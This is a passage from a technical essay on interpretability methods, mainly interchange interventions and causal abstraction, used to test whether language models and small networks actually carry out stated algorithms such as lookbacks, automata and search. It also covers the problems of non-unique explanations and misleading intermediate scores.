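A third experiment by Li and colleagues suggests caution about claims that models commit to an answer early. On yes-or-no questions that the model answered differently in different samples, its answer probabilities favoured one side from the first steps on, but when they read the same activations through a separate prompt, both answers kept some support until the last step. An algorithm with a variable for "the current answer" could therefore pass or fail on these models depending on which reading defines the variable.

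### What a full test looks like

The best example of a stated algorithm that passes its test comes from a single forward pass through a large model. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and asked it what one character believes a container holds.

In the proposed algorithm, the network numbers the characters, containers and drinks in the order they appear in the story. It uses the numbers of the character and container in the question to retrieve the number of a drink, first or second. It then uses that number to retrieve the drink itself. Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback.

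The algorithm predicts that the final position holds the drink's number (first or second) before it holds the drink itself, and interchange interventions can distinguish the two. The answer is the second drink, coffee, in the base story and the first drink, tea, in the source story.

| Run | First drink in the story | Second drink in the story | Number looked up | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base | beer | coffee | second | coffee |
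| source | tea | another drink | first | tea |
| base, with the number from the source | beer | coffee | first | beer |
| base, with the drink from the source | beer | coffee | second | tea |

The swaps produced both predicted results. Swapping in the last-position activation from a layer between 34 and 52 made the model output "beer", and swapping in one from after layer 56 made it output "tea". "Beer" is the more informative result because, as with the swapped shapes, it isn't the answer in either run. Our swap of a leftover 9 into the puzzle is informative for the same reason, since "35+9=44" appears in neither the run on 3, 5 and 7 nor the run on 9, 10 and 11.

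Further swaps located the other variables. For example, the numbers for character, container and drink are all at the word for the drink, in layers 33 to 38. The mechanism also held for a set of stories written by other researchers.

Each experiment used 80 cases with the same structure, all of which the model had already answered correctly. In the test of the drink itself, the swap worked in all 80, so the true success rate is above 96.3% with 95% confidence. That is enough for an algorithm with two lookups, but in a loop of 222 steps, a failure rate of up to 3.7% per step would guarantee nothing about the outcome. The model also answered in a single pass, so it had no later text in which to correct an edit.

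### The closest cases over time

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) applies the same kind of swap to a model with six wordless steps. The task is to update a running state with one input after another, so the answer $s_3$ depends on the state $s_2$ and the last input $x_3$. The experiment pairs prompts with the same $x_3$ but different $s_2$, and copies the activations from one run into the other at a single step.

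| Place of the swap | Answer changes | Answer becomes that of the source run |
|---|---|---|
| marker that opens the wordless steps | 98.7% | 90.1% |
| step 1 | 97.5% | 80.1% |
| step 2 | 91.0% | 71.5% |
| step 5 | not given | 0.5% |
| step 6 | not given | 0% |

These rates are high given that the network could have worked out the old state from the original inputs, which were still in the prompt. By step 5, the answer no longer depended on what the swap replaced.

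However, the two prompts share $x_3$, so the algorithm always predicts the source's own answer. An activation that already held $s_3$ would give the same result as one that held $s_2$. Suppose the task were addition, with 5+4=9 as the base and 6+4=10 as the source. A swap that yields 10 could have carried either the 6 or the 10. If the source were 6+7=13 instead, carrying the 6 would give 6+4=10, while carrying the answer would give 13.

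In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025), Zhang, Du and colleagues study a loop that passes through written text. A finite-state automaton has a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each pair of state and input. The simplest of their three tasks is addition modulo 60, where input 20 takes the automaton from state 50 to state 10. They trained small GPT-2-style networks to read a list of inputs and write the state after each one. Each step is a single token, and the whole state of the algorithm is visible in the text.

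Patching identified the same components at every step, mainly the late feedforward layers at the last written state. This is encouraging because a loop requires a translation that works at each step. The claim that the network contains an automaton rests mostly on another result: inputs that lead to the same state activate almost the same neurons, and inputs that lead to different states activate different ones. But the state is also the next token, so in a network that predicts it correctly, neurons near the output that raise that token's score will vary with the state. This result therefore adds less evidence beyond the network's accuracy than it seems to.

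Zhang and colleagues' test of robustness to errors is closer to what causal abstraction requires. They put false states into the written text and let the network continue. False states further back made almost no difference, as expected of an automaton, whose next state depends only on the current state and the next input. When the most recent state was false, accuracy fell to 0.017. They treat this as a weakness, but an automaton should continue from the false state. If the state after 50 is 10 and we change 50 to 51, the next state should be 11, which a score that expects 10 will count as wrong. But a network that guesses among 60 states would also be right about 1.7% of the time. To decide between these explanations, we need to know how often the network wrote the successor of the false state.

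After further training on texts with such errors, the network gave the originally correct state 89.6% of the time. Probes suggested that it recovered the true state from its earlier activations. The network had become better at calculating, but it no longer followed an automaton that reads the last written state.

The automaton also failed to describe longer runs. An automaton works the same way for any number of inputs, but networks trained on up to 20 inputs completed 99% of sequences correctly at length 20, 86.8% at length 22, 24% at length 24 and none at length 30. The automaton is therefore, at best, an accurate description of these networks up to about the length of their training examples.

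### Searches inside networks

Unlike addition modulo 60, a search can run into dead ends. The clearest older example of a search is a transformer with 1.2 million parameters that finds paths in trees. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained it on 150,000 trees of 16 nodes each. The prompt lists each connection in the tree as a pair of nodes, then gives the goal and the root, and the network writes the path from root to goal. It was right on 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

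The proposed algorithm is backward chaining, which starts at the goal and climbs from child to parent. This is easier than searching downward because a node may have two children but only one parent. The first of the network's six layers joins each parent to its child, and the attention head in each of the other five finds the parent of the node reached so far, so the network can climb five levels.

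To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that should be equivalent according to the algorithm. They replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at that height above the goal. With $L$ for the loss, a measure of prediction error, the share of performance that survives is

$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

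where $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss of a model that guesses. For paths of up to five levels, it was close to 100%. The heads' outputs evidently contain nothing else that the prediction needs. But a head with no effect on the prediction would also score 100%, so the test depends on separate evidence that the head is in use. An interchange intervention would instead bring in a different node and predict the wrong turn that the network should then take.

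For longer paths, the network climbs from several nodes at once, stores the partial paths at spare positions in the prompt and joins them. Swapping the contents of those positions made no difference on paths of up to four levels but had a large effect on paths of more than five. The last two layers also use a rule of thumb that favours child nodes with children of their own. Describing even this tiny network therefore takes three mechanisms, and backward chaining alone describes it accurately only on short paths.

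The search also happens across the network's layers, not in the text it writes. On a short path, the network has worked back from the goal to the next move before it writes anything, much like the network that settled on 3×7+5. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies a version of the task done in text, in which a one-layer network writes the path from the goal to the root and then reverses it. The network has to recognise the root as the place to turn around. The paper proves mathematically that training can produce this procedure, but an experiment would still be needed to show whether a particular trained network follows it.

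A network trained to play Sokoban carries out a search over time. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can't undo a bad push. The network is recurrent, meaning it updates the same memory at every time step. Its training only rewarded good play and didn't supply a search procedure. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the memory contains a plan from which they could predict the network's moves about 50 steps ahead. They describe the plan as causal, so altering it should alter the network's moves.

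*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of how the plan develops. Certain memory channels each represent a kind of move at each square. The connections between them extend the plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. An obstacle puts a negative value into a channel, and the same connections carry it back along the plan, erasing the last few moves and letting another route replace them. This is a form of backtracking that we can trace in the network's weights.

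Recurrent memory suits the step condition much better than a language model's cache does. It has the same layout at every step, so one translation can apply throughout. Each update also overwrites the last, so if we alter the plan, later steps have no older copy to read, though the network still receives the board as input and might compute the old plan again. The network often walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it time to plan, so a description that assigned one step of search to each move would be wrong. Taufeeque and colleagues call their account partial, and it isn't yet a complete algorithm that we could run beside the network and compare with it after every change.

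### What the successes have in common

A limited literature search found no experiment from 2026 or earlier that uses interchange intervention to test whether a full-size reasoning model follows a search or proof strategy. One may exist, but it isn't prominent. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) say in *Opening the Black Box*, their survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, that the field still has no unified theory. One of the clearest algorithms they describe is backward chaining in the six-layer network.

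The studies that come closest to testing an algorithm all had an unusually convenient state to look for:

| Study | State | Where it is | Length of the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | order of mention | fixed words in a story template | one pass |
| *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* | running state | numbered wordless steps | six steps |
| Zhang and colleagues | one of 60 states | last written token | up to about 20 steps |
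| Brinkmann and colleagues | node above the goal | one layer per level | five levels |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | planned moves | fixed channels of the memory | about 50 moves ahead |

In the first four, the researchers had designed the task, so they knew the correct value of the state at every point. They could also find matching places in two runs without interpreting any text. Sampling played little part. Brinkmann and colleagues used greedy decoding, and the swaps in the belief and wordless-step experiments were scored on a single answer, so random choices could not accumulate.

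Fixed formats can also make a test misleading. Pan and colleagues describe models that did arithmetic without writing out the steps, treating every operation as if order didn't matter, as it doesn't in addition. This worked as long as the problems followed a template, but performance collapsed when the premises came in random order. A researcher who tested only the template could have wrongly concluded that the models calculated step by step.

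Our puzzle lacks most of these conveniences. The model that Lee and colleagues trained on puzzles of this kind may be the best place to start, because its attempts follow a regular format. Researchers could swap a leftover number between two of its runs and check whether the model's next attempt is the one predicted by the search. The test would use a case where the predicted attempt appears in neither original run.

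## Does passing the test single out one algorithm?

Even if the model's next attempt is always the one that depth-first search predicts, a different algorithm might also pass the test, perhaps under a different alignment. How easily this happens depends on which alignments researchers allow. If they allow all of them, almost every algorithm passes on almost every network.

### Alignments that do the computing

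Distributed alignment search recodes a layer's activations by rotating them, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible recoding. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unrestricted recodings, every algorithm for a task passes all interchange interventions on every network that solves the task. They make five assumptions:

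- One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions suggest how a suitable recoding could work. After a swap, the recoded activations contain one part from the base run and one from the source run, and together the parts still identify both inputs. The recoding then has to turn this mixture back into ordinary activations. Since it may be any function, it can map each mixture to an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. In that case, the recoding computes the answer and the network only has to output it.

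Sutter and colleagues also trained small reversible neural networks to do such recodings. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, the two-variable algorithm then scored almost perfectly in every layer, including the third, where rotations do badly, so the test no longer gave evidence about where the network stores its variables. Even in a network with random weights, the best of five attempts reached an IIA of over 80%.

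They found the same with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. It reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights. These results go further than the theorem, because an untrained model doesn't solve the task, so the ability to solve it must have come from the recoding.

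The theorem covers only deterministic models without loops. But we can unroll a generation into such a model by fixing the sampler's random numbers and the maximum length, so the length of a trace alone probably doesn't prevent the theorem from applying.

### Simple alignments can also disagree

An obvious reply is to allow only simple recodings, such as rotations. A rotation of 16 neurons has at most 120 adjustable angles, so it can't treat every combination of inputs as a special case. In the 410-million-parameter model, the IIA under rotations rose during training roughly in line with the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to favour rotations, but that they can't justify the preference formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy. And a network may store a variable in a way that no rotation reveals, as some small recurrent networks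 do, so a test limited to rotations can miss it.

Even without any recoding, one network can have many perfect explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They searched through groups of neurons and ways of reading truth values from them. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. Across networks of different sizes, fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect alignment. The median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 with two neurons per hidden layer to 3,700 with five.

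These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because many of the alignments place the same algorithm in different neurons. The task also has only four combinations of truth values, so a wrong algorithm has few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of operations rose to about four. A reasoning model handles far more varied tasks, so it may have fewer explanations per neuron, but nobody can enumerate them to find out.

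It is also debatable whether an explanation has to be unique. Méloux and colleagues note that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. A researcher who only wants to predict or control a model could accept either of two equally good algorithms. This choice is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know what the model will do on a puzzle outside the test, because the two algorithms may give different answers there.

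### An older argument about implementation

Philosophers had a similar dispute earlier. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that if implementing a program only means that a system's successive states can be paired with the program's, then practically any physical system implements any program. David Chalmers replied that the parts of the program's state must correspond to separate parts of the system, and that those parts must affect one another as the program's do. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, observe that the theorem of Sutter and colleagues revives Putnam and Searle's argument, this time against Chalmers's stricter definition.

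They accept the conclusion in part. On their account, a system implements an algorithm relative to a class of allowed recodings, and with no limit on the class, every network that meets the theorem's assumptions implements every algorithm for its task. They illustrate this with a second circuit for the shapes task. It computes whether the first pair matches ($Y_1$), works out the answer $D$ in a single step from all four shapes, and copies $D$ to the output. It never computes whether the second pair matches ($Y_2$). But $D$ is true exactly when $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ agree, so we can recover the missing variable:

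$$Y_2 = [Y_1 = D]$$

With this recoding, the usual algorithm passes every test on the second circuit, but the interventions are strange. To set $Y_1$ to True without affecting $Y_2$, we have to fix $Y_1$ and also replace the rule for $D$ with one that looks only at the second pair. Many people would deny that this circuit compares the second pair.

In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) assume that a network's features come in blocks, one for each variable of the algorithm. They prove that we can recode the numbers inside each block in any reversible way, and move the features to new positions, without losing any abstraction built on the blocks, as long as we update the alignment. Every other recoding destroys at least one such abstraction. The recoding of the second circuit does this because it mixes $Y_1$ with $D$.

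A recoding that stays inside one block is therefore harmless, however complicated it is. One that mixes blocks may not be, even if it is very simple. This is a better criterion than complexity, but the theorem's guarantee covers the right variables only if the researcher starts with the right blocks.

The result also matters for long traces. If the network changes how it represents the pool as the text grows, and the change stays inside a block, only the alignment needs updating. But refitting the alignment at every step would bring back the freedom that a single translation removes.

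### Predicting new inputs

Geiger and colleagues put more weight on predicting new cases than on limiting the recoding. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces shown on cards. If the child does this by judging each pair and then comparing the judgements, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. An explanation that holds only for the original cards is poor, even if it passes every test on them.

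The same requirement exposes the flexible recodings. On sentences about giving and receiving, the recodings generalised to new sentences with familiar names, but the IIA was low when Sutter and colleagues used different names for fitting and testing. Researchers therefore have to hold out whole kinds of input, not just a random sample of examples. For our puzzle, we could fit the alignment on numbers up to 10 and test it on larger ones, or fit it on the first 50 steps and test it on later steps.

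Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, provide evidence that alignments found with ordinary methods can pass such a test. They used algorithms that earlier studies had checked on familiar inputs to predict whether a model would answer correctly on unfamiliar ones. One of their five tasks asks whether an item costs between two amounts, and one unfamiliar version of it replaces the dollar sign with the lira sign.

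Their best method takes the part of the activations that carries a variable $V$, copies it from the new input into runs on several familiar inputs, and measures how strongly the model still gives its answer to the new input. With $Y$ for the answer and $B$ for the rest of the activations, this estimates

$$P(Y \mid V) = \mathbb{E}_B\big[P(Y \mid V, B)\big]$$

If the answer stays the same under these changes of background, the method predicts that it is correct. The method's average score on a standard measure of how well correct answers are ranked above incorrect ones was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. This result suggests that the variables are more than by-products of fitting an alignment. It is weaker evidence for the complete algorithms, because two algorithms that share the variable $V$ would make the same prediction.

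### What a score of 80% can hide

An intermediate score is hard to interpret. For example, in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small GPT-2 model to evaluate "($a$ and $b$) or $c$", where each letter stands for a statement that is true half the time. In one layer, before the model had finished the calculation, they found a feature that seemed to carry the final answer, with an IIA of about 78%.

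The feature probably carried only $c$. We can work out what such a feature should score when we treat it as the answer. If $c$ is true in the source run, the network and the algorithm both give True after the swap. If $c$ is false, the network's answer depends on "$a$ and $b$" in the base run, while the algorithm's depends on "$a$ and $b$" in the source run. That expression is true a quarter of the time, so the expected score is

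$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\left[\left(\tfrac34\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac14\right)^2\right] \approx 0.81$$

A description that assigns the wrong variable to the feature can therefore score about 80%, and more data won't reveal the mistake.

Li and colleagues found the problem by grouping the inputs. They connected two inputs whenever swaps in both directions gave the predicted result, and looked for groups in which at least 98% of pairs were connected. The inputs split into those where "$a$ and $b$" is false and those where it is true. Swaps mostly succeeded within each group and often failed between groups, which showed that the algorithm needed a separate variable for "$a$ and $b$". After adding it, they repeated the procedure and separated $a$ from $b$.

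They conclude that the network computes "($a$ and $b$) or $c$" and not "($a$ or $c$) and ($b$ or $c$)", which always gives the same answer. The evidence for the first formula is good because only that formula has a variable for "$a$ and $b$". A fair comparison would also require an equally thorough search for the second formula's variables.

Sorting can also produce misleading successes. In another experiment, Li and colleagues looked for a feature in Llama-3.1-8B that represents the language people speak in a city. The IIA was 14.3% overall, but about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. Within each group the algorithm predicts no change, so a feature with no effect would also score close to 100%.

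The network may follow different algorithms on different inputs. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, allow for this by assigning each input to the algorithm that best describes the network's behavior on it. Inputs that fit none of the algorithms go to a trivial one, which amounts only to the claim that something in the network carries the answer. They define the strength of a combined description as the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial algorithm.

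They tested this on 64 logical formulas with another small GPT-2 model. When they required an IIA of 100%, no single algorithm covered more than half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When they required only 80%, every algorithm and every combination covered all the inputs, so they couldn't use coverage to choose between them.

Combining algorithms makes a description more accurate but easier to fit after the fact. Pîslar and colleagues chose the groups using the same swaps they used to score them. A combined description explains more if a rule can predict which algorithm applies to a new input. Li and colleagues tested such rules on a task where Gemma 2 2B had to retrieve an item from one of ten similar phrases. An algorithm that finds the phrase by its position worked near the beginning and end of the list but not in the middle. The algorithm had an IIA of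 90% on new inputs selected by a rule based only on position.

### Long traces allow more choices and weaker claims

In a long trace, the algorithm could change over time as well as between inputs. A researcher might claim that the model searches for 40 steps and then recalls the solution. If the switch can come at a different place in every run, the researcher can put it wherever the search stops matching. The claim becomes testable if a rule set in advance fixes the switch, such as switching when only two numbers remain. Choosing the step boundaries or adding a checking routine after seeing the results gives the researcher the same kind of freedom.

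A description can also pass because it has very little content. For example, "the model reasons, then answers" could have one variable for the complete state at the end of the reasoning and one for the answer. Copying that state from another run also copies that run's answer, so the description scores 100% both on a network that searches and on the one that settled on 3×7+5 at the start. This is the trivial algorithm again, and its perfect score doesn't make it a better explanation than a depth-first search that scores 85%.

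The share of inputs a description covers isn't a sufficient measure of its strength, because it ignores how specific the predictions are. At the start of our puzzle there are nine possible moves, three of which are products. Random guessing gets the exact move right 11% of the time, but gets its type (product, sum or difference) right a third of the time. A score of 80% for the exact move could therefore be more informative than 90% for the type.

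### An edit that separates two searches

Depth-first and breadth-first search are both specific algorithms, but they are hard to tell apart on three-number puzzles. Every solution uses all three numbers, so each complete line consists of two moves. If both searches order their moves in the same way, they check the complete lines in the same order and find the same solution to every puzzle. They differ only in when they carry out the first moves.

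The text may not distinguish them either. Suppose a network works out the results of all nine first moves without writing them down, and mentions each result only when building on it. It could then write the original trace word for word, even though its search is breadth-first.

The earlier change of the leftover number to 9 doesn't distinguish the two searches, since both would then stop at 35−9=26. We need to edit the list of untried moves at a point where the two searches should have different lists. After failing to find a solution from 35 and 3, depth-first search still has to try 3×7. Breadth-first search has already done so and stored the result, 21 with 5 left over. If we now mark 3×7 as tried, depth-first search ends without a solution, while breadth-first search still reaches 21+5=26.

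| Edit | Depth-first search | Silent breadth-first search | Network that settled on 3×7+5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| change the leftover to 9 after 5×7=35 | 35−9=26 | 35−9=26 | 21+5=26 |
| mark 3×7 as tried before the search starts | no solution | no solution | 21+5=26 |
| mark 3×7 as tried after 35 and 3 have failed | no solution | 21+5=26 | 21+5=26 |

The source run could have to make 22 from the same numbers. In that run, depth-first search fails to make 22 from 21 and 5 before it finds 15+7=22. Between those two steps, its list no longer marks 3×7 as untried. We would copy only the part of the activations that records this. If we also replaced stored results such as 21, we would remove the solution from the breadth-first search too.

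The early edit is an essential control. If the late edit has no effect, the search may be breadth-first, but we may also have edited the wrong activations, or the network may have restored 3×7 by rereading the text. In the last two cases, the early edit should also have no effect. We therefore have good evidence of breadth-first search only if the network fails after the early edit and succeeds after the late one.

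### Which comparisons a score can support

Suppose we make 100 edits to a network that searches breadth-first: 45 change the leftover, 45 remove 3×7 early and 10 remove it late. Breadth-first search scores 100% as an explanation, but depth-first search still scores 90%, which many researchers would count as a success. On the ten late removals, breadth-first search scores 100% and depth-first search scores 0%. If the two algorithms were equally good, all ten results would be unlikely to favor the same one ($p = 0.002$). To compare two algorithms, we should therefore use the interventions for which they predict different results.

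A fair comparison also requires that both algorithms use the same rule for dividing the text into steps, and alignments from the same restricted class, fitted with the same effort on other puzzles. A higher score is then evidence that one algorithm predicts the network's response to these interventions better than the other. We can't rank algorithms by scores from different studies, or prefer a vague description to a specific one because the vague one scores higher.

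A score also can't rule out algorithms that nobody has tested. Pîslar and colleagues note that every task has infinitely many algorithms, since we can always add useless steps. Suppose both edits work as intended, and 70 of 100 late removals end without a solution while 30 still reach 21+5=26. Depth-first search is then the better of the two descriptions, but it is wrong about 30 runs, and an algorithm that sometimes works out 3×7 in advance might account for all of them.
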